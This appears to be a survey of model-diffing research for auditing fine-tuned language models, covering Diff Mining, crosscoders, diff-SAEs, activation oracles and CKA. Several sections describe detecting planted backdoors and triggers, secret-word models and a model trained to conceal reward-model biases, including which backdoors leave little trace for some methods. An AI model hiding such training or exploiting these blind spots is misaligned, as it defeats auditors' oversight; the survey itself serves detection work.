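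To compare the oracle with ADL, they put it into the same investigating agent, gave it activation differences and asked it what was happening in the text. They tested six models trained on half harmful advice and half ordinary conversation. Both methods averaged about 2 out of 5, slightly better than chatting alone. A grade of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the advice, such as risky finance. For a higher grade, the agent had to notice that something was wrong with the model, but only one of the six misbehaved much outside its subject, so there may have been little more to find. The oracle's practical advantage is that it needs no tuning, whereas setting ADL's steering strength took about 100 trial runs.

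Specific facts were harder to extract. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle the activations from the sentence "My name is" followed by one of the names. When asked for details such as favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model without oracle training. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. The oracle is often wrong and rarely expresses uncertainty, which is a serious drawback for an auditor who can't check the answer.

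Oracles are also hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may just reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that. The biographies avoid this problem because the answers aren't in the prompt. The paper reports that using activations from several layers and positions and a better set of training conversations improves the oracles somewhat, but predicts larger gains from a better unsupervised training task.

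A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, needs no questions or labelled answers. One network describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. They are trained to make the rebuilt activation closely match the original. This training includes only single activations, so in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) first tested whether such a system can also interpret sums and differences, using word analogies of the form "king − man + woman". Depending on the model, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and hardly any mentioned the subtracted word.

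They then gave it the differences between Taboo models and their originals, and it named the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. On the harmful-advice models, the method did better than only chatting with the models but worse than the best diffing methods.

### Diff Mining

If fine-tuning shifts a model's activations towards cake, it should also make cake-related words a little more likely as the next token, even where they would be absurd. They may remain far too unlikely for the model ever to write them, but the change is still measurable. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for it in the logits, the scores that a model gives every token in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, they compute

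Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and then rank all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. The conference abstract of *Diff Mining* describes the result as a set of "amplified or suppressed" tokens that serves as a fingerprint of the training, but the procedure in the full paper counts only the amplified ones.

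For the cat-loving model, "cats" was among the top tokens at 11.7% of positions, "cat" at 10.4% and "kitten" at 9.9%. The top tokens also included fragments of computer code. For a model trained on the false baking advice, they included "Technique", "Precision" and "Frozen". "Frozen" probably appeared because one of the false tips is to use frozen butter. For a Taboo model whose secret word was "smile", the top tokens included "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis".

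Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the baking advice mixed with different amounts of unrelated data. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, up to two unrelated documents for each baking document, and agents that used its tokens earned higher grades. Mixing in unrelated data therefore does more to hide the trace from ADL than to remove it. But the comparison covers one set of false facts on one small model, and it used the logit-lens form of ADL, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than the Patchscope form.

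If a model has learned several things, a single ranked list mixes them together. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues arrange the increases in a table with a row for each position in the texts and a column for each token. They then apply non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as a product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries. This groups tokens that tend to rise together. In a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capitals, which match the headings of the invented documents, so the trace includes the format of the training data as well as its subject.

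The hardest test was the model with 52 supposed biases of reward models, and it was also trained to conceal them. With rank truncation of the weight change, an investigator had found at most three. Diff Mining's tokens relate to at least a third of the 52. "Kotlin" (a programming language), "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements were near the top of the list, and "AI" was on it at about 60% of positions, which fits the theme that all the biases share. The tokens also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which match a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought up "odds".

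### What access each method needs

Anyone with the weights of both models can use all of these methods. The differences between the methods matter when a developer offers an outside auditor less access.

| Method | What the auditor needs from both models | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | Weights | None to rank the directions |
| ADL | Activations, and the ability to change them | Ordinary text |
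| Activation oracle | Activations | An oracle trained on the original model |
| Diff Mining | Scores for every token in the vocabulary | Ordinary text, a shared vocabulary |
| Chat-only agent | Replies | Well-chosen questions |

Diff Mining needs much less access to the models than ADL does, but more than a chat window provides. Both methods take little compute, since ADL runs each model on 50,000 tokens and Diff Mining on 30,000.

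In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared weight differences, ADL and Diff Mining on the same five backdoors, planted in Qwen3.5-4B. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that brings up whales when triggered. On the standard versions of the backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method. However, ADL and Diff Mining can detect a backdoor only if it leaves a trace in ordinary text. Both did badly on versions that left very little trace, while the best weight-based method was mostly unaffected.

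### Topic, behaviour and trigger

Most of the successes above only name a subject. With ADL, the agent reached the grade for the broad topic three times as often as the grade for details. The reward-model biases show how much the subject alone can leave out. "Kotlin" corresponds to the belief that reward models penalise nullable types, a feature of that language, and "math" to the belief that they like answers which reassure the user that mathematics is hard. Kocher and colleagues could make these matches because they had the list of biases. An auditor without the list would know to ask the model about Kotlin, but would still have to find out how the model behaves on that subject.

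Implanted facts are an exception, at least when the method generates text instead of listing words. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a technique that gives the model a deliberately vague opening and amplifies the difference between the two models' scores at every step. It recovered exact names and numbers from the training documents, and it also produced the name Elena Rodriguez in models trained on four unrelated subjects. The language model that wrote the documents had evidently kept reusing the name, so its appearance reflected how the data was made rather than what the developers meant to teach.

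A trigger is harder to establish than a fact, because the auditor has to show that the trigger changes what the model does. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for triggers by ranking tokens by how closely their activations matched the directions the fine-tuned layers had learned to respond to. The true trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data. They then trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in these harmless models, so an auditor who finds such a token still has to test whether adding it to a prompt changes the model's behaviour.

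## Which concepts do a base model and its fine-tuned version share?

The Activation Difference Lens can show that fine-tuning shifted a model's activations towards the concept of cake, but the base model also had that concept. Fine-tuning might have added a concept that the base model lacked, or made the model use an existing one more often. In an audit, labels and probes made for the base model may still work for an existing concept, but they won't cover a new one. A crosscoder is meant to distinguish these cases by describing both models with a single dictionary.

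### One code and two decoders

Researchers run both models on the same text and record the activations at the same layer. For each token, an encoder turns the two activations into one list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. Two decoders then use this list to rebuild the two activations:

h(base) ≈ f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + … + b(base)

h(chat) ≈ f₁d₁(chat) + f₂d₂(chat) + … + b(chat)

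Each latent has one activation, which both models share, and two output vectors. The b's are constants. Here "chat" stands for the fine-tuned model, since most of this work compares a base model with its chat version.

The original crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues minimises the squared error of both reconstructions plus a penalty:

loss = ‖error(base)‖² + ‖error(chat)‖² + λ · Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

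The last term, called an L1 penalty, charges for every active latent in proportion to its activation and the lengths of its two vectors. If only the chat model uses a concept, a base vector for it would add to the penalty without reducing the error, so training should shrink that vector to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore sort latents by comparing the two lengths:

Δ_norm = ½ · (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

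*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent base-only if this number is below 0.1, shared if between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if above 0.9. A latent with a chat vector of length 2 and a base vector of length 0.1 has a value of ½ · (1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975, so it is chat-only. The table gives three more cases.

| Length of chat vector | Length of base vector | Δ_norm | Class |
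|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | shared |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | none of the three |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.975 | chat-only |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.025 | base-only |

A latent counts as chat-only when its base vector is less than a fifth as long as its chat vector. Some papers instead divide the chat length by the sum of the two lengths, which gives 0.67 for the second row, so their figures aren't interchangeable with these. Both versions ignore direction, so two vectors of equal length score 0.5 even if they point different ways. In that case, "shared" means only that both models use the latent.

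### How the penalty produces false chat-only latents

The latents in Lindsey and colleagues' method fell into three distinct groups, which made the method seem to work well. Minder and colleagues show that the L1 penalty can produce such groups in two ways, even when the models have the same concepts.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a latent has activation 1, λ is 2, and the concept contributes a vector of length 5 to the chat model's activation but only 1 to the base model's. With a decoder vector of length d in the right direction, the loss for a contribution of length c is (c − d)² + 2d, which is lowest at d = c − 1. The chat model's decoder vector therefore has length 4 and the base model's has length 0, so Δ_norm is exactly 1, although the base model has the concept at a fifth of the chat model's strength. The base model's contribution becomes part of the reconstruction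 error.

The second artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when a crosscoder represents a shared concept with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire on the same tokens, instead of with one shared latent. If both output vectors have length 3 and the activation is 1, the penalty is 3 + 3 = 6 with either representation, so the loss is the same. The separate latents would lead an auditor to report that fine-tuning had removed one concept and added another. The team found such pairs in their trained crosscoder, with both vectors pointing in the same direction.

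To detect both artefacts, they developed Latent Scaling. It takes the chat vector of a supposedly chat-only latent and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations over many texts:

β(base) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β · f(x) · d(chat) − h(base)(x)‖²

A second fit, to the chat model's activations, gives β(chat). The test statistic is the ratio ν = β(base)/β(chat), which should be close to 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and close to 1 for one that both models have equally. In the shrinkage example, if nothing else lies along that direction, β(base) is 1/4 and β(chat) is 5/4, so ν is 0.2. This is the correct ratio of the concept's strengths in the two models, which the decoder lengths did not show.

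The same calculation can distinguish the artefacts. After shrinkage, the missing concept should be in the base model's reconstruction error. After decoupling, it should be in the reconstruction itself, because other latents supply it. The researchers compute a separate ratio for the error and the reconstruction, and accept a latent as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

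### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The length comparison classified 3,176 of its latents as chat-only, but most of these failed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of clearly shared latents. The ones with the worst ratios were also the hardest to interpret.

They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. It keeps only the most strongly active latents in each batch of text, an average of 100 per token. Without the penalty, a base vector can have any length that helps the reconstruction, so nothing forces it to zero. Decoupling also becomes wasteful, because a split concept uses two of the allowed latents instead of one.

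The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled far fewer latents chat-only, and most of those passed. At every threshold, more of its 3,176 most chat-leaning latents passed than of the 3,176 from the L1 version. Comparing lengths also became a reasonable guide, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.87 between Δ_norm and the two ratios. The results were similar for Llama 3 chat models and for models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning and medical knowledge.

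An intervention supports this. The researchers took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the chat vectors of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Over the start of a reply, the more chat-leaning half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher Δ_norm did no better than the other half, but ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling identified the useful ones.

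The two crosscoders captured about the same amount of the difference between the models, but only one labelled it correctly. Neither captured all of it. Using every latent reduced the difference by 78% over the start of a reply and by 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct reduced the difference slightly more than the latents did.

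### What chat training added

The surviving chat-only latents correspond to recognisable parts of an assistant's job. One detects false statements by the user, and others detect jokes, missing information, requests for summaries and the length of answer the user wants. A latent for personal questions reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?".

Several latents concern refusal, but they respond to different reasons for refusing, which an auditor looking for a single refusal concept would miss. One activates on requests for harmful instructions. Another reached an activation of 48 on a remark about disliking French people but stayed at zero on a question about building a bomb.

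About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at only these tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This closed the gap at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. Much of what makes Gemma a chat model therefore happens at the template tokens, which had little significance in the base model's training.

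These latents may be concepts that chat training created, or old concepts that now fire on different text. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish the two. The base model's training data surely included text about fear and false claims, and chat training may have connected those existing concepts to the new situation of being asked a question. Minder and colleagues also studied only the middle layers of small models.

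### Dictionaries trained on the difference

BatchTopK removes the two artefacts but leaves a bias towards shared latents. A shared latent reduces the error for both models while using only one place in the dictionary, so a latent that helps only one model has to reduce that model's error by an unusually large amount to be included. The dictionary is therefore most likely to miss subtle or rare changes, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to find.

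Follow-up work to Latent Scaling questioned whether crosscoders should be the default tool and tested two simpler methods on Gemma 2 2B. The first trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat model alone, then used Latent Scaling to pick out the chat-specific latents. The second trained a sparse autoencoder, often called a diff-SAE, on the differences h(chat) − h(base). Both methods found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder had.

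The diff-SAE was also much better at explaining behaviour. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap and its leftover error closed 30%, while for the crosscoder both figures were about 60%. The percentages needn't add up to 100% because the effects of the reconstruction and the error overlap. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage didn't come from a bigger dictionary.

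In a two-week project, Jacob and Santiago trained a diff-SAE on the same two models and looked for the latents behind particular differences in behavior. They picked a token at which the two models' predictions diverged sharply, then calculated which latent would bring the base model's prediction closest to the chat model's. In one case, a user had asked for a translation of something inappropriate. At a point in the reply where the chat model had written "you", the base model gave a 99% probability to an opening quotation mark, which usually led to a translation. Steering the base model with the top latent raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the divergence.

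Other latents affected the overall style of answers. Subtracting one stopped the chat model from playing a character when asked to, and adding it made the model accept a strange role-play request that it would otherwise have refused. Another made the model express uncertainty about questions with definite answers. One latent mostly suppressed the phrase "or concerns". In a hybrid model built from the base model's early layers and the chat model's late ones, it cut the share of replies continuing with that phrase from 42% to 2%. The project was short and its results are preliminary, but the steering tests make these latents' labels some of the better-supported ones.

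A diff-SAE is less suited to finding what the models share. If the activation along some direction rises from 0 in the base model to 4 in the fine-tuned one, the difference is the same as if it had risen from 10 to 14. To find out whether a concept is new, an auditor still has to look for it in the base model, using Latent Scaling or another method.

### Reserving latents for one model

A crosscoder can be designed from the start with latents reserved for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the dictionary into a shared part and a part exclusive to each model, where the other model's vectors are fixed at zero. The paper mainly compares two unrelated models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Qwen's part contained a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama's part contained one for American exceptionalism.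 Steering with each latent had a strong effect on its own model and almost none on the other.

On artificial data with known answers, the crosscoder with reserved space found more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also misclassified more shared concepts as exclusive. In the real models, most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two of three training runs with identical settings, so chance also affected which latents were found.

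Jiralerspong and Bricken also use "exclusive" carefully. They claim that Qwen has a distinct direction for agreeing with the Communist Party's positions and that this direction has no linear counterpart in Llama, though Llama can discuss those positions. The same caution applies to a base model and its fine-tuned version, because a dictionary compares representations and the two models may represent one concept differently. In early experiments on such pairs, the design tended to learn "mirror" latents, another form of decoupling in which the two exclusive parts contain near-duplicates of one concept.

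### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning is especially hard for a crosscoder. If a model has learned one false fact about baking, the change affects few tokens and is small even there, so the dictionary can ignore it and still reconstruct both models well. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that makes ignoring it expensive:

delta loss = ‖(h(fine-tuned) − h(base)) − Σ zⱼ(dⱼ(fine-tuned) − dⱼ(base))‖²

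Here zⱼ is the activation of latent j, and the sum runs only over the 80% of latents reserved for differences. The other 20% help to reconstruct the activations but can't be used to explain the change. To make a weak change easier to see, the researchers also had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, and ran both models on all the answers.

They tested the design on ten model organisms, including models with false beliefs, a Taboo model, the cat lover, and models trained on harmful advice. For each model, they took the three latents with the highest ratio of fine-tuned to base length and checked them by steering and by reading the passages that activated them most. At least one of the three latents passed for each of the ten models. An earlier design that reserves some latents for shared concepts succeeded on six models. Plain BatchTopK crosscoders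 succeeded on four or five, depending on the setting and on which passage of the paper you read.

The method looks so hard for differences that it might invent them, so Kassem and colleagues trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The ratio (0.5 means equal lengths) stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every reserved latent, and none of these latents passed the steering test. This rules out inventing differences between identical models, but not mislabelling real ones. It is a good control, and most of the other methods could use one like it.

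By default, the training text included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor wouldn't have. The researchers report that the results were qualitatively similar without it. A grader shown only the method's output identified the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well as agents using the Activation Difference Lens, except on the cat-lover model, where the agents did better.

In steering experiments, the base model's later layers responded as expected to latents that stood out because their vectors were longer in the fine-tuned model. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, but it agreed when the researchers added the baking latent's vector. The misalignment latent likewise made base models give harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the misalignment direction is an ability that the base model has but doesn't normally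 use. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that fine-tuning reuses the functions of existing neurons. The baking case is less clear, because the vector came from the fine-tuned model and could have carried the false fact into the base model instead of activating something already there.

### Transcoder adapters

A crosscoder shows that the residual stream differs at one layer, but not which computation made it differ. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, address this by modelling the change in the MLP blocks. They take a reasoning model, replace every MLP with the base model's version, and train a small sparse network T at each layer to supply what is missing:

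h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP_base(h′) + T(h′)

As before, h′ is the residual stream after the attention block. T has 8,192 features per layer in the smaller of the two experiments, and training penalises their activity. Each feature's output is by construction part of the difference between the models, so there is no need to sort features by the lengths of their vectors.

The smaller experiment compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on transcripts from its R1 reasoning model. When the mixed model used the base model's MLPs without adapters, its top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens. Adapters with an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per token reduced this to between 13.6% and 9.2%. Ordinary transcoders, which imitate a whole MLP, typically need 20 to 200 active features per token, so the change made by fine-tuning is evidently much simpler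 than the computation it changes.

A language model sorted the features by the text that activated them. About 48% looked like general language features, and 37% responded to technical content such as mathematics or code. Only 9% related to habits that distinguish reasoning models, such as hesitating or checking. A feature marks text on which the MLP's output changed, and the change may be a slight rescaling of something the base model already did, so the 85% in the first two groups don't necessarily represent new knowledge of language or technical subjects.

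Hu and colleagues then traced what makes the reasoning model write "Wait". In one example, the model had correctly worked out that the answer was 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The features that promoted the word drew mostly on the base model's own representations and on features that fire at the template tokens. No feature appeared to check the answer, and the answer had no noticeable influence on the prediction. Fine-tuning seems to have trained the model to write "Wait" automatically, though the base model's MLPs may do some checking that this analysis can't detect.

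The study identified 5,623 features involved in hesitation, or 2.5% of the total. Removing them from the adapter reduced occurrences of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of the replies. Accuracy fell on only one of four benchmarks, the AIME competition, from 26% to 20%. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model also shortened its replies, but reduced accuracy slightly more.

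This is unusually strong causal evidence for a set of features found by comparing models, but it covers only the MLP blocks. The mixed model keeps the reasoning model's attention blocks, so the analysis leaves out any changes in them. Hu and colleagues showed only that those changes don't produce long reasoning by themselves.

### The SimPO comparison

Most of the work described so far looks for a change that someone made deliberately. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) asked instead why one released model is more popular than another. They compared the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further with SimPO, a method for training on people's preferences between answers. The SimPO version scores higher on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous replies.

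The paper first trains a BatchTopK crosscoder directly on the two models and finds no latent exclusive to either. Most values of Δ_norm lie between 0.3 and 0.6. The paper suggests that SimPO adjusts preferences without adding new representations, which is plausible. But a crosscoder's bias towards shared latents would also hide small differences, so the result is weak evidence that the models had none.

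The published percentages come from a second approach. The team compared each tuned model separately with the original pretrained Gemma and used Latent Scaling to find the latents specific to the tuned model. They found 113 for the instruction-tuned model and 92 for the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described each latent from the documents that activated it most and assigned it to one of 30 categories. The team then compared the share of latents in each category. The approximate counts in the table's last column are calculated from the published shares.

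| Category | Share, instruction-tuned | Share, SimPO | Reported change | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 → 19 |
| Language skills | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 → 8 |
| Instruction following | 1.79% | 4.49% | +151.7% | 2 → 4 |
| Model self-reference | 8.04% | 4.49% | −44.1% | 9 → 4 |
| Hallucination detection | 3.57% | 1.12% | −68.5% | 4 → 1 |

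Boughorbel and colleagues describe these changes in their abstract as enhanced safety mechanisms and reduced hallucination management, but the counts can't support that. The rise of a third in safety is one extra latent out of a smaller total, and the largest increase is two latents. Training the same crosscoder again could easily shift the numbers by that much, judging by how often latents appeared in one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's runs but not another.

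Even a reliable count would be weak evidence of ability. A model with four latents for following instructions isn't necessarily twice as good at it as a model with two, since one broad latent can do the work of several narrow ones. The team didn't steer with the latents or remove them, and says it can't establish a causal link to performance. Instruction following has by far the largest percentage increase in the table, but in LMArena's voting data, which offers a rough check, SimPO gained 12 points in that category, compared with 20 overall.

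### Concepts that are missing from the dictionary

All these comparisons depend on a dictionary that can represent what changed. Many auditors will start from an existing dictionary for the base model, because training a new one for every fine-tuned version takes a lot of compute. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tests how well such a dictionary describes what an adapter adds. It uses Gemma 2 9B, four LoRA adapters of different ranks trained on 10,000 general instructions, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the base model.

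At six layers, Prasanth K subtracted the base model's activations from the adapted model's and used the base model's dictionary to reconstruct the difference. The relative error ranged from 1.13 to 2.46. Always outputting zero would give an error of 1, so the dictionary did worse than that at every layer and rank. New sparse autoencoders trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on text they had not been trained on.

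However, the base model's dictionary was at a disadvantage in this test. It had learned to reconstruct whole activations, but the test gave it only a small remainder. A sparse autoencoder also adds a constant vector to every reconstruction, and that vector may be longer than the remainder. This may be why the error was largest at layer 5, where the adapters' contribution was smallest. A fairer test would run the full activations of both models through the dictionary and subtract one reconstruction from the other.

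Prasanth K also reports that the new dictionaries' directions have little in common with the old ones. The average cosine similarity between a new direction and its closest match in the old dictionary was 0.071, which the paper compares with an expected value of about zero. But the closest of 16,384 random directions in a space of this size would score nearly 0.07, so the new directions were about as unrelated to the old ones as random directions would be. Some of this difference may be noise from training. The paper did not check for this by comparing two dictionaries trained separately on the base model. The adapters also left the model's answers to test prompts unchanged, so it isn't known whether the old dictionary was missing anything that affects behaviour.

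These results are compatible with the earlier finding that base-model dictionaries largely carry over to fine-tuned models. If the adapter's contribution is a tenth as long as the whole activation and perpendicular to the rest, a dictionary that misses only that contribution loses just 1% of the activation's squared length. The dictionary would score almost perfectly on the usual measure of reconstruction for the fine-tuned model, even though it had no latent for what fine-tuning added.

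## What do comparisons between layers show?

A crosscoder compares two models at one layer, which researchers have to choose in advance, and training it takes a lot of computing power. Researchers can also score how similar two layers are, for every pair of layers, without training anything. An auditor can't identify concepts from these scores alone, but might be able to use them to decide which layers to search.

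### The similarity heat map

To make a similarity heat map, researchers run two models on the same inputs and record the activations at every layer, often averaging over the tokens so that each input gives one vector. They then score the similarity of every pair of layers, one from each model, and show the scores as colours in a grid, with rows for the first model's layers and columns for the second's. When the second model is a fine-tuned version of the first, the diagonal compares each layer with its counterpart. If fine-tuning had changed only the last few layers, the scores along the diagonal would be high until those layers. When researchers compare a model with itself, the diagonal is all 1s and the other cells show how quickly the activations change with depth.

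The usual score is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate, and let Y be the same table for the other layer. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The tables need the same inputs but not the same number of columns, so one can compare models of different widths.

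CKA ignores rotations. In this example, Y is X turned by 90 degrees:

| Input | Row of X | Row of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Each activation is perpendicular to its rotated copy, so their cosine similarity is 0. XᵀX is diagonal with entries 6 and 2, YᵀY is diagonal with entries 2 and 6, and the only non-zero entries of YᵀX are 6 and −2. The score is therefore (36 + 4)/(√40 · √40) = 1, even though the cosine similarity is 0.

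Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change CKA, because CKA depends only on the inner products between the activations of different inputs. It measures how similarly two layers arrange the inputs, which is useful for comparing models trained separately, whose coordinates needn't match. But a fine-tuned model starts with its base model's coordinates, so ignoring rotations discards information. If fine-tuning rotated all the activations at a layer, CKA between the two models at that layer would still be 1, even though a probe trained on the base model could stop working.

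### High scores for different models, low scores for similar ones

CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 10, and each also has ten directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other layer. Half of each layer's variance has no counterpart in the other, but CKA is 10²/(10² + 10 · 1²) = 0.91. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces this to the squares in the formula. A related score, the normalised Bures similarity, adds the variances without squaring them, so it would give 0.5 here. A single input with an extremely large activation can also dominate CKA, because it creates a high-variance direction by itself.

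A high score is therefore weak evidence that two models behave alike. A backdoor may use directions that account for very little of the variance, and if none of the inputs contains the trigger, a backdoored model could score close to 1 at every layer. Conversely, a 2023 study by Davari and colleagues, cited in Billa's *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), found that one can manipulate CKA values without substantially changing what a network does.

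Noise can also lower the CKA score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) calculates that adding strong, irrelevant noise across many dimensions to one of two identical representations lowers their CKA to at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. For 4 dimensions and 400 inputs, that is 0.1.

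CKA is too high when it is computed from too few inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows this with unrelated tables of random numbers. For two such tables with n inputs and d coordinates each, CKA is about d/(n + d), so 290 inputs and 768 coordinates would give 0.73. Real activations are less spread out than random numbers, which reduces the bias, but language models often have thousands of coordinates per layer. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a study of image models, linear CKA stabilised at about 10,000 images, and a version that gives more weight to close neighbours needed 30,000.

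CKA can also be low when two layers agree on which inputs are similar. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that if both layers rank all the distances between inputs in the same order, but one stretches the long distances more, they score below 1 even though every input has the same nearest neighbours in both.

A debiased version of CKA corrects most of the inflation from small samples. *Geometric Stability* (2026) describes a variant that first reduces both layers to the components that explain 99% of the variance. Dropping the other components removes weak noise, but it could also remove the weak directions that a narrow change might use, so this variant is probably a poor choice for an audit. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased, and proposes a different measure with error bounds that don't depend on the number of dimensions.

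### Do the late layers change most?

To save computation, developers often freeze a model's early layers or put LoRA adapters only in the late ones. They do this because earlier studies, nearly all on the older model BERT and its relatives, found that late layers change most during fine-tuning. Billa tested whether this holds more widely, using 240 training runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including two models that weren't transformers.

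Each run trained a model further on Wikipedia text with one objective, such as predicting the next token. Billa recorded the activations for 290 inputs at seven depths before and after training, and measured the change using 1 − CKA and the Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. A straight line fitted to the seven measurements has a positive slope if the change grows towards the output.

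The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training, by both measures. It tended to be steeper when the new objective differed more from the model's original one.

The slope might only reflect how training works. The gradient passes backwards from the output, so the late layers may receive larger updates. To test this, Billa repeated the training with "equal steps", rescaling each layer's update after every training step to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights, without changing the update's direction. If larger updates were the whole explanation, the slope should disappear.

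The table gives Procrustes slopes for four small models and two objectives. SimCSE, a contrastive objective, trains a model to produce similar vectors for two noisy copies of a sentence and different vectors for different sentences. In models with sequential blocks, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it, while in models with parallel blocks, attention and the MLP read the same vector.

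| Model | Blocks | Next token, ordinary | Next token, equal steps | SimCSE, ordinary | SimCSE, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | sequential | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| Pythia 160M | parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.11 |
| CodeGen 350M | parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

Larger updates explain the pattern in some cases but not others. With next-token training, the slope remained in three of the four models and disappeared in Pythia. With SimCSE, it disappeared or reversed in all four. Billa suggests that SimCSE gives the early layers almost no gradient in these models, so equal steps mostly magnify noise there. In BERT, the slope remained for all four objectives tested.

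Billa attributes part of the difference between the small models to their block structure, but the larger models don't follow the same pattern. With next-token training and equal steps, the slope was 0.10 for OPT 1.3B and 0.27 for Pythia 1.4B, the opposite order from their smaller versions. Billa acknowledges that the difference depends on scale and that a causal claim would need models that differ only in block structure.

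Late activations could differ more from the original than early ones even if every layer had learned the same amount, because the residual stream carries changes forward from earlier layers. A slope that remains with equal steps therefore doesn't prove that the late layers learn the most. The result for the small Pythia model shows that this accumulation doesn't always produce a slope, but it may contribute to the slopes in the other models.

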